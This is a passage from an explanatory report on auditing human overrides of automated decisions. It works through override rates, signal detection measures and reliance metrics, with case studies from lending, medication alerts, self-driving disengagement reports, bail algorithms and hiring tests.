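| Case and reviewer | Application 4471, reviewer 12 | Differences between reviewers, and agreement when two people see the same case |
| System version and cutoff | Version 3.2, cutoff 620 | Changes in the error rate or override rate after an update |
| Output | Score 612, refuse | Low-side and high-side overrides, and whether staff override mainly near the cutoff |
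| Information shown | Score, payment history, income records | Whether the reviewer could have noticed an error |
| First judgement | Approve, before seeing the output | How often the output changes the reviewer's mind, for better or worse |
| Final action | Override: approve | The override rate |
| Time taken | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Workload, and whether rushed reviews miss more errors |
| Reason | Code 7: temporary hardship, now over | Which reasons lead to good decisions |
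| Later outcome | No default after 24 months | Whether the approval turned out well |

The lender must record every decision, including the ones its staff accept. If it records only the 248 overrides, it cannot calculate the override rate without the total of 10,000 decisions, and it cannot tell whether reviewers spend less time on the cases they accept.

Software should fill in the version field automatically. Knight Capital's staff believed that all eight servers had the new code, so a version number typed in by hand would have been wrong for the server that failed. Recording the cutoff also helps reveal when a manager quietly lowers it, because the change would appear in the log even though no individual decision looked overridden.

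The log should preserve what the reviewer saw at the time, since files change afterwards. An investigator who knew only that the relief valve at Three Mile Island was open might blame the operators for ignoring it, even though their instruments indicated that it was closed. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide to reviewing decisions under the GDPR, distinguishes the "designers" who set up human intervention from the "assessors" who carry it out. Records of what assessors were shown and how long they took help to distinguish their failures from those of the designers. If every reviewer misses the same error because the relevant document was not on the screen, the designers are at fault.

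The reviewer's first judgement is the field that takes the most effort to record, because the reviewer has to study the case before seeing the software's answer. It is also the only field that measures overreliance directly, since it records what the reviewer would have decided alone. An organisation could collect it for a random sample of cases to limit the extra work.

Review times need careful interpretation. A 10-second review may mean that the reviewer was careless or that the case was obvious, and a 20-minute review may include a break. A team's average review time is more informative than the time spent on one case.

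The outcome field is empty when the officer makes the decision, so someone has to fill it in later. The log should distinguish "not yet known" from "can never be known", and most refusals should get the second label. If both are left blank, an analyst may treat every blank as a loan that did not default.

Organisations should record a stop separately from other overrides, because counting it as thousands of overrides would make that month's override rate meaningless. The entry should show when the first warning appeared, when somebody halted the process, how many decisions took effect in between and what state the system was left in. The delay between warning and halt is the most useful of these figures, because a stop is less beneficial the later it comes.

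Detailed logs also create privacy risks for applicants and staff. The example uses "temporary hardship" because the lender can learn whether this kind of reason is reliable without storing the woman's medical history. The EDPS also advises organisations to mask sensitive data that a reviewer does not need. Staff privacy is harder to protect because an organisation cannot compare reviewers without identifying them somehow. But reviewers who expect managers to use the log against them may write whatever is safest.

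### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

Many organisations ask reviewers for a reason only when they override, which makes accepting the software's decision easier than rejecting it. Sterz and colleagues suspected that this difference in effort would lead reviewers to let some decisions stand, and a simple calculation shows how that could happen.

Suppose a reviewer values getting a case right as much as saving ten minutes of work, and only overrides require an explanation, which takes five minutes to write. Let r be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the software is wrong. Accepting is worth 10 × (1 − r) minutes to the reviewer, and overriding is worth 10 × r − 5. Overriding is better only when r is above 75%. If neither choice required an explanation, or both required the same one, the threshold would be 50%. Requiring an explanation only for overrides therefore leads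 the reviewer to accept every decision they think is between 50% and 75% likely to be wrong.

The lender would not want this. It should prefer an override when r × L > (1 − r) × K, which means r > K ÷ (K + L). If each kind of mistake costs £1,000, the right threshold is 50%. A threshold of 75% would be right only if a wrong override cost three times as much as a missed error. Five minutes of staff time is trivial to the lender next to a £1,000 loss, but the reviewer has to spend the five minutes and does not bear the loss.

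There is a reasonable argument for keeping the burden unequal. Green found that people who can overrule an algorithm typically do so in the wrong cases, and having to write down a reason may discourage overrides that rest on a vague feeling. An organisation should want a high threshold where a wrong override could be disastrous, as with the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. But it would do better to set that threshold openly than through paperwork, because the length of a form has no particular connection to the harm a wrong override would do. A tedious form also deters good overrides whose reasons are hard to put into words.

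SB 947 instead requires a manager to find evidence for the software's recommendation to dismiss a worker before accepting it, but not to justify rejecting it. This makes sense if wrongly dismissing someone is worse than wrongly keeping them. Under US lending law, a lender that turns down a consumer has to give specific reasons if the applicant asks, whether a person or software made the decision. Lenders often give these reasons unprompted. Both rules depend on what happens to the person affected, which seems a better basis than whether the reviewer agreed with the software.

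Requiring a full explanation of every decision would be fairer to reviewers who override, but very expensive. If review costs the lender £40 an hour, five-minute explanations for the 9,752 accepted decisions would cost about £32,500 a month, slightly more than the £32,000 that review saves. Reviewers would probably be copying and pasting most of the explanations within a week.

A cheaper arrangement is to have reviewers choose a short reason code for every decision, whether they accept or override, and to ask for a full explanation in a random 5% of cases after they decide. The explanations would cost about £1,700 a month, and reviewers could not avoid them by accepting. If the lender collects a first judgement, it can ask for the reason then. The reviewer explains their view before knowing whether it conflicts with the software's, so disagreeing takes no extra work.

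## What does an override rate show?

An override rate shows how often people change an automated system's decisions, but not whether they change the right ones. It adds right and wrong overrides together, so it depends on the system error rate (p), the catch rate (h) and the wrong-override rate (f):

override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

An organisation that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns, so it cannot work out any of them. Suppose the lender has a second person, Reviewer B, check the same 10,000 decisions as its existing reviewer, Reviewer A. B catches only 20 of the 200 errors and wrongly reverses 228 correct decisions. That makes 248 overrides, exactly as many as A. The override rate is 2.48% in every row of this table:

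| Situation | p | h | f | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2% | 75% | 1% | 148 |
| Reviewer B | 2% | 10% | 2.33% | 408 |
| Flawless software, needless overrides | 0% | No errors to catch | 2.48% | 248 |
| Poor software, no wrong overrides | 10% | 24.8% | 0% | 752 |

With no review, 200 of the lender's decisions would be wrong. A misses 50 of these and adds 98 new mistakes, which leaves 148 wrong decisions. B misses 180 and adds 228, which leaves 408, about twice as many as with no review. If each mistake costs £1,000 and each review costs £2, A saves the lender £32,000 a month and B costs it £228,000.

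B catches about 20 errors, four times as many as someone would catch by overriding 248 decisions at random. But only one decision in 50 is wrong, so more than 200 of B's 248 overrides still reverse correct decisions.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how widely results can vary at a given override rate. If an AI system is right in seven cases out of ten and a person overrides three, the person may fix all three errors or reverse three correct answers. Final accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The range narrows as the software improves. For the lender it runs from 95.5% to 99.5%, which sounds narrow but means anything from 48 to 448 wrong decisions a month. (This assumes only two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one always gives the right one.)

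They also propose a score for the quality of a person's overrides, from 0 for the worst result possible at that override rate to 1 for the best. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.10. These scores equal their catch rates, which happens whenever the override rate is at least as high as the system error rate. The score is a fairer comparison than the override rate, but calculating it requires knowing which decisions were wrong, which the next section discusses.

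### Signal detection theory

A reviewer can do badly because they cannot tell wrong decisions from correct ones, or because they intervene too readily or too rarely. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. In this theory, every case gives the reviewer some evidence that the decision is wrong. Wrong decisions give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and some correct decisions give more than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides when the evidence exceeds a level called the *criterion*.

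The reviewer's ability to tell the groups apart is called d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas for the simplest version, in which both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A criterion of 0 is midway between the two averages, and a positive criterion means the reviewer wants stronger evidence before acting.

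| | z(h) | z(f) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.67 | −2.33 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Reviewer B | −1.28 | −1.99 | 0.7 | 1.64 |

B is much worse at recognising errors. B makes more than twice as many wrong overrides despite having the stricter criterion, because B's two curves overlap so heavily that many correct decisions look suspicious enough to exceed even a strict criterion.

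The theory also gives the best criterion for a reviewer of a given ability. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, it depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. In the lender's terms, a reviewer should override when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one:

(1 − p) ÷ p × K ÷ L = 0.98 ÷ 0.02 × £1,000 ÷ £1,000 = 49

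A reviewer makes the fewest wrong decisions by overriding only when a decision is more likely wrong than right. Correct decisions outnumber errors 49 to 1, so the evidence of an error must be strong enough to overcome those odds. Under the equal-width assumption, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of 49 divided by d′. For A that is 3.89 ÷ 3.0, or about 1.3, so A's actual criterion of 0.83 is too low. At 1.3, A would catch 116 errors instead of 150 but would reverse only 25 correct decisions instead of 98. The number of wrong decisions would fall from 148 to 109. A's override rate would also fall, from 2.5% to 1.4%, and a manager who watched only that rate might think A had stopped paying attention.

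If an uncaught error cost £5,000 and a wrong override still cost £1,000, A's best criterion would be about 0.76 and A's best override rate about 2.7%, slightly above the present rate. B should override almost nothing at either price. Telling B to be stricter or more lenient would not make B's reviews worth paying for, though better training or more information in the file might.

Langer and colleagues argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both the person's ability and their willingness to intervene. They also point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well people detect unfair outputs. Suppose the lender's software refuses more applicants from one neighbourhood because more people there have missed payments. Some of those refusals may count as errors under one standard and none under another, so the same reviewer's catch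 rate and d′ would depend on the standard chosen.

Software design can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who compare designs by accuracy and by agreement with the AI will miss changes in how much evidence people require. This matters for oversight because reviewers using two different screens could be equally accurate even if one group misses more errors and the other reverses more correct decisions.

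Real evidence often does not follow two bell curves of equal width, so Wixted suggests asking people how confident they are in each answer. Their ratings show how the catch rate and wrong-override rate change together as the criterion moves, without assuming curves of that shape. In a small test, a reviewer may catch every error, and z is infinite for a catch rate of 100%. If the reviewer catches all ten errors, the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, giving 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 95%. Wixted warns that if many people score 0% or 100%, the test probably needs fixing.

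### Measures of appropriate reliance

A catch rate does not show how many of A's 50 missed errors came from overreliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this by having people decide once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates from the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept to the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.
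- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

Suppose A would have recognised 160 of the 200 errors alone and kept to that judgment on 150 of them after seeing the software's answer. A's relative self-reliance is 150 ÷ 160, or 94%, and overreliance explains only ten of the 50 missed errors. If A would have recognised 190 alone and still caught 150, relative self-reliance drops to 79% and overreliance explains 40 of the 50. The catch rate is 75% in both cases. A needs more knowledge or information in the first case and should probably see the software's answer later in the second.

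Suppose A at first disagreed with 490 of the correct automated decisions but then accepted 392 of them. A's relative AI reliance is 392/490, or 80%, and the other 98 are the wrong overrides.

These measures need four pieces of data for each case: the person's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many workplaces never have a first judgement, and that people who record one may cling to it. Clinging to it could make reviewers look more independent than they are in normal work. A lender that collects first judgements for only a random sample of cases can check for this by comparing the override rate in the sample with the rate in its other cases.

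Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that it is misleading to judge reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be correct. Following advice that was 95% likely to be right is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own judgement. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and picks the one with the better expected result.

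The comparison separates *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Imagine 100 disagreements in which the AI is right 60 times and the reviewer 40 times, and each file contains enough information to settle the disagreement. A reviewer who sides with the AI 60 times has the right reliance level, so any loss is discrimination loss. If the reviewer picks those 60 cases at random, only about 52 of the final decisions will be correct, compared with 60 if the reviewer had always followed the AI.

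Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

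This method needs the same four pieces of data as Schemmer and colleagues' measures, plus the information in each case and the value of each outcome. It also needs enough similar cases to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Guo and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower bounds for the ideal result when nearly every case was unique, as with written documents.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. The 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used different ones. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so there is much less evidence about how professionals would score.

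### Medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. A doctor overrides an alert by prescribing the drug anyway. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, repeats an estimate that clinicians override more than 90% of alerts from software that supports clinical decisions.

A high override rate may mainly reflect poor alerts. If 900 of 1,000 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor with perfect judgement will override those 900, a rate of 90%. A doctor who dismisses nine in ten alerts without reading them will have the same override rate but will ignore about 90 of the 100 relevant alerts. Frequent irrelevant alerts can also lead a careful doctor to start dismissing alerts unread.

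Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. The average conceals a large difference between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
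|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

This is close to a real version of Reviewers A and B. The override rates are almost identical, but clinicians were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital with these results should probably show fewer allergy alerts and find out why its clinicians ignore the kidney ones. An inappropriate override did not necessarily harm the patient, so these figures do not measure how much damage the overrides did.

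### Self-driving disengagements

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning any deactivation of the autonomous mode. Journalists and investors often divided each company's miles by its disengagements and treated the result as a safety ranking.

The ranking rewarded companies whose test drivers rarely took over, whatever the reason. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's software would cause five crashes if nobody intervened. The first company's drivers take over 50 times and prevent all five crashes. The second company's drivers take over ten times and prevent two. The first company gets 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second gets 10,000, so the second looks five times as safe even though it had three crashes and the first had none. Companies also tested on different roads, and drivers have fewer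 reasons to take over on an empty suburban street than in a city centre. A public ranking gives companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, even though test drivers are there to make them.

When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement, its *Final Statement of Reasons* made the narrower criticism that "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations" made it harder to see the events that mattered for safety. The replacement rules, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, require a report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure that affects driving. The DMV defines such a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The rules no longer require reports of precautionary takeovers.

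Manufacturers must also report collisions and vehicles that become immobilised, depending on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Collision reports matter because they can reveal some of the errors that a driver failed to catch, which a count of takeovers cannot show.

The new rules should produce more useful reports, but companies still have to judge what counts as a failure. If a driver brakes because the car seems to be approaching a cyclist too fast, the software may have failed, or it may have been about to slow down. Companies that classify such cases differently will report different numbers for equally safe cars.

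### Fixed thresholds and trends

Some guides give a minimum override rate. ThinkTech suggests that a rate consistently below 5%, in work where some disagreement is expected, may mean that people are approving decisions without really reviewing them, though it could also mean that the AI is very accurate. By this standard, both of the lender's reviewers look suspect, although A is useful. The Spanish police who followed VioGén in 95% of cases are exactly at the threshold.

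The lender would do harm by enforcing a 5% minimum. Its reviewers would have to override 500 decisions a month, of which at most 200 could be errors. They would reverse at least 300 correct decisions, so even if they caught every error, they would leave more wrong decisions than the software alone. Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis implies that the same problem arises whenever the override rate is more than twice the software's error rate. A 5% minimum can also be far too low. If software is wrong 30% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 10% of its decisions meets the minimum but misses at least two-thirds of the errors.

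An override rate is more informative when combined with even a rough estimate of the system error rate, because the catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the system error rate. Among the 1,000 decisions that the lender's software marks as uncertain, 12% are wrong. If a reviewer overrides only 2% of them, the catch rate is at most one in six, so the lender knows it has a problem without examining any overrides.

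ThinkTech recommends comparing the override rate with a baseline from the first months of use, when reviewers were probably more vigilant. This is better than a universal threshold because it allows for differences between systems. But reviewers may also override more at first because they distrust unfamiliar software, so a later decline is not necessarily a loss of vigilance. Suppose the lender's monthly overrides fall from 248 to 174. At least three different changes could explain it:

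| Change | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors missed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate halves to 1% | 75 | 99 | 25 | 124 |
| Catch rate falls to 38% | 76 | 98 | 124 | 222 |
| Wrong-override rate falls to 0.24% | 150 | 24 | 50 | 74 |

If the override rate drops suddenly on the day of a software update, the software is probably the cause. A slow decline under the same version is more likely to come from the reviewers, unless the applicants have changed too. If the lender assigns cases at random, reviewers working in the same month face roughly the same system error rate, so a difference in their override rates shows that they are behaving differently, though not which of them is better.

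Trends for one person are much less reliable than trends for a team. A reviewer who handles 500 cases a month at the lender's usual rate will average about 12 overrides, but anything from 6 to 19 in a month is normal variation. A manager who questions someone for dropping from 15 overrides to 8 may well be reacting to chance.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss a similar choice between checklists and experiments. Checklists are easy to use, but oversight that does not work may still pass them. Experiments can measure whether reviewers detect and correct errors, but they take much more time and expertise. Langer et al. suggest using experiments when a checklist does not give a clear answer. An override rate can likewise serve as a simple check, with an unexplained change leading to an audit.

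The audit should cover accepted decisions as well as overrides. If the lender's auditors can recognise the errors, checking all 174 overrides would show whether wrong overrides have fallen, in which case about 150 would be correct rather than about 75. Checking 1,000 accepted decisions would help distinguish between the other two explanations, since the auditors should find about 13 errors if the catch rate has fallen and only two or three if the software has improved.

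## How can an organisation tell whether an override was right?

An audit of overrides works only if someone can tell which decisions were wrong, and often nobody can. The obstacle is the unobserved alternative. A lender cannot see how a loan it refused would have turned out, whoever made the decision:

| Software's decision | Officer's action | What the lender later sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts | Whether the borrower repays |
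| Approve | Overrides and refuses | Nothing |
| Refuse | Overrides and approves | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refuse | Accepts | Nothing |

Waiting for repayments therefore tests only the low-side overrides. The lender also never finds the good applicants whom both the software and the officer turned down. Courts have the same difficulty, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a hearing or commit a crime outside jail. Statisticians call this the "selective labels problem".

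### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose the software would approve 1,000 applicants. The officer refuses 200 of them and approves the other 800, of whom 40 (5%) default. An analyst might apply that 5% to the 200 refusals and conclude that the officer turned away 190 applicants who would have repaid.

The analyst's figure assumes that the officer picked the 200 more or less at random. If the officer saw something worrying in those files, perhaps 60 of the 200 would have defaulted, and the software alone would have had a default rate of 10%, twice the analyst's figure. The lender's records would be the same in both cases. Because the lender can't tell from them how many of the 200 would have defaulted, the software's default rate could be anywhere from 4%, if none had, to 24%, if all had.

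The bias is the default rate among everyone the software would approve minus the rate among those the officer also approved, here 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points. It makes the software look better than it is, and it is larger when the officer is better at spotting bad risks.

### A supervisor who may never learn

Missing outcomes also distort what reviewers learn from experience. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the business school ESMT Berlin, mathematically models a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. The doctor does not know whether the machine's judgement is better than their own, but starts with a belief about how likely that is.

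For each patient, the doctor combines their own opinion, the machine's recommendation and this belief, and orders a biopsy if cancer seems likely enough. The biopsy shows whether the machine was right, and the doctor updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Without a biopsy, the doctor leaves the belief unchanged. In the model, this is called "verification bias". When the doctor and the machine disagree, a doctor with a high opinion of the machine follows it and one with a low opinion overrules it.

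As a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, suppose a machine could be one of two kinds. The better kind flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients, the worse kind flags 70% and 20%, and the doctor's accuracy is in between. The machine is in fact the better kind, the doctor currently follows it, and 100 of the next 1,000 patients have cancer.

The machine recommends 180 biopsies, of which 90 find cancer and 90 do not. Each cancer found multiplies the odds that the machine is better by about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7), and each needless biopsy halves them (0.1 ÷ 0.2). After 90 of each, the doctor has lost all confidence in the machine, even though it is better. The doctor never counted the 810 healthy patients for whom the machine correctly advised against a biopsy, because no biopsy confirmed that they were healthy.

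The doctor now goes back to their own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine would have spared. Many of these turn out to be healthy, so the doctor's confidence in the machine recovers, and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that it never ends if the disease is rare enough. If m is the share of patients with cancer, the average change per patient in the logarithm of the odds, while the doctor follows the machine, is

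m × 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) + (1 − m) × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2)

With these numbers it is negative whenever m is below about 23%.

When a disease is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the machine is the worse kind and 500 of 1,000 patients have cancer. If the doctor follows it, it finds 350 cancers and leads to 100 needless biopsies. This looks impressive because nobody sees the 150 cancers it misses. If more than about 44% of patients have cancer, the doctor may settle permanently on following the worse machine, but may also end up correctly ignoring it.

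Seeing the outcome for every patient would solve both problems, and so would treating unconfirmed cases as evidence. The better machine in the first example recommends against a biopsy for 82% of patients and the worse one would do so for 75%, so each recommendation against a biopsy is weak evidence that the machine is better. Together, the 820 recommendations against a biopsy outweigh the evidence from the needless biopsies it recommends. A doctor is unlikely to do this calculation in their head, but a hospital's statistician could. A doctor who gives the machine's mistakes enough extra weight will always reject a worse machine but may also reject a better one, so simply being more suspicious does not reliably solve the problem.

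The model does not show how often real doctors make these mistakes, and many missed cancers eventually come to light. A lender is less likely to discover its errors, because refused applicants usually go away. The model shows that frequent overriding can occur without any dislike of machines, and that a reviewer's long experience with a system is weak evidence of the system's quality if the reviewer saw the results of only some decisions.

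### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes for bail decisions. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

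By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime before the case ended. This gave the researchers a clear standard for a good decision. Their method has four steps:

1. They relied on near-random assignment. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined who heard a given case. Judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants.
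2. They estimated the missing outcomes. For all defendants with risk scores up to a certain cutoff, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gives the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had gone free, as they would have under the algorithm.
3. They repeated this for many cutoffs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%.
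4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who released 90% of defendants, for example, faced a comparison with the 90% whom the algorithm rated safest.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, will override it often and still be rated as equally skilled.

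The lender could use the same method. Suppose it randomly assigns the applicants the software would approve to different loan officers. One officer approves 80% of them and 4% of those loans default, while another approves 90% and 5% default. Extending a straight line through these two points to an approval rate of 100% gives an estimated default rate of 6% if the software decided alone. Out of every 100 applicants, the stricter officer's 80 loans account for 3.2 of the 6 expected defaults. The other 2.8 would come from the 20 people that officer refused, a default rate of 14%. Whether 14% justifies a refusal depends on what the lender earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one.

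An estimate based on a line through two points is little more than a guess. The researchers had much more data, from 62 judges. Many of these judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually did not have to extend the line far.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a judge who released the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is quite uncertain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

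Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. The uncertainty in the 14.7% estimate alone means that the 9% could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, but the judges do not seem to have been detaining especially dangerous people.

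The main result was similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent crime. When they extended the line no further than the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without near-random assignment, they could only have placed the share between 0% and 98%.

This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment for Green's claim that people usually override in the wrong cases. But it comes from judges who generally made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers who spend longer on a case may learn more that is missing from the algorithm's data.

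### What set the better judges apart

The better judges did not override more or less often than the others. They also did not differ clearly in experience, gender, race or political affiliation. The only background that predicted performance was police work. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, which suggests that they were adding useful information. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

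The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They demanded money bail more often, while the better judges more often used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

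The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

These findings suggest asking whether a reviewer's reason refers to relevant facts that the software lacks. George Mason University (2021) describes buyers at a US car-parts retailer who learn things from talking to suppliers that an algorithm cannot find out. An override based on such a conversation is more promising than one that gives extra weight to a figure already in the model.

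This method is unlikely to help an employer grade individuals. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify a particular judge's performance reliably. The differences between judges were not just luck, because results in the first half of a judge's cases predicted results in the second half. But the researchers could describe the good and bad groups more confidently than they could place individual judges in them.

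### A randomised trial that favoured the judge

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a different result in Dane County, Wisconsin. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score that comes with a recommendation. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge was randomly assigned to see the PSA's output or not. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

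The researchers considered two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then committed a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. The second kind can't be observed, but randomisation lets them measure how the PSA changed its frequency. Suppose each group has 900 defendants, and the judge gives signature bonds to 620 people who commit no crime in the group with the PSA and 600 in the group without it. Random assignment means both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend. If 20 more of them got signature bonds with the PSA, about 20 fewer must have faced unnecessary cash bail, even though nobody knows the total in either group.

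Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the PSA alone had determined the decisions. The trial included no such cases, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. This range was narrow enough to be useful because, when the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. In those cases the judge had released the person, so the researchers could see the outcome.

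The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on substantially more people than the judge did. The number of new crimes by people with signature bonds did not clearly differ. The judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At lower weights the result was ambiguous, and the PSA did not do better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judge. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

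### How both studies could be right

The most important difference is that Angelova and colleagues compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, and Ben-Michael and colleagues did not. Imagine 100 defendants, 25 of whom would commit a crime if released without cash bail. A judge and an algorithm rank them in exactly the same order of risk, but the judge demands cash bail from the riskiest 20 and the algorithm from the riskiest 35:

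| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail for people who would have offended | 8 | 12 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | 12 | 23 |
| People released without cash bail who offend | 17 | 13 |
| Total errors | 29 | 36 |

By Angelova and colleagues' method, the judge and the PSA tie, because they would choose the same people at the same release rate. By the Dane County method, the judge does better, 29 to 36, unless a missed crime is more than 2.75 times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. The PSA might therefore rank defendants well but recommend cash bail too often. If so, the county could fix much of the problem by raising the cutoff. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, that where to put the cutoff is a question of values that data cannot settle.

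The studies also measured different outcomes. Misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city included missed court dates, while the main Dane County results counted only new crimes. The decisions differed too, because some people pay cash bail and go home. One judge in ten in the larger study beat the algorithm, so a good judge in Dane County would not contradict that study's findings.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of judges with algorithms have had mixed results, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. An organisation should therefore be reluctant to rely on either study's answer. It needs to decide how bad each kind of error is, then test its own reviewers with its own software.

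### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied overrides in hiring at 15 companies, covering more than 300,000 hires in low-skill service jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. Applicants took a test, and an algorithm rated them green (high potential), yellow or red, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. The jobs typically last about three months. Hires rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, who stayed 17 days longer than reds.

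Managers sometimes hired applicants the test had rated yellow when applicants with the better rating, green, were available. Normally nobody would learn how the rejected green applicants would have done, but some of them were hired later for other openings. They stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicants who had been chosen ahead of them. The more often managers overrode the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave.

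In the six companies where the researchers could measure output, such as calls completed per hour, they found no evidence that the exceptions were better workers, which a manager might offer as a reason to overlook their leaving earlier.

The comparison is clever, but it leaves out greens who were never hired. Those who were still available weeks later may also have differed from those who had found work elsewhere. The results come from short-lived jobs with measurable output, so they are less useful for judging overrides when hiring a surgeon or a head of sales, where a test captures less of what matters.

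### Methods an organisation can use

The easiest step is to assign cases to reviewers at random. Each reviewer then gets a similar mix, so the organisation can compare their results and estimate some of the missing outcomes, as Angelova and colleagues did. Random assignment does not change the kind of review anyone receives. The main drawback is that specialists can no longer take the cases that suit them, although a bank could still randomise within each speciality.

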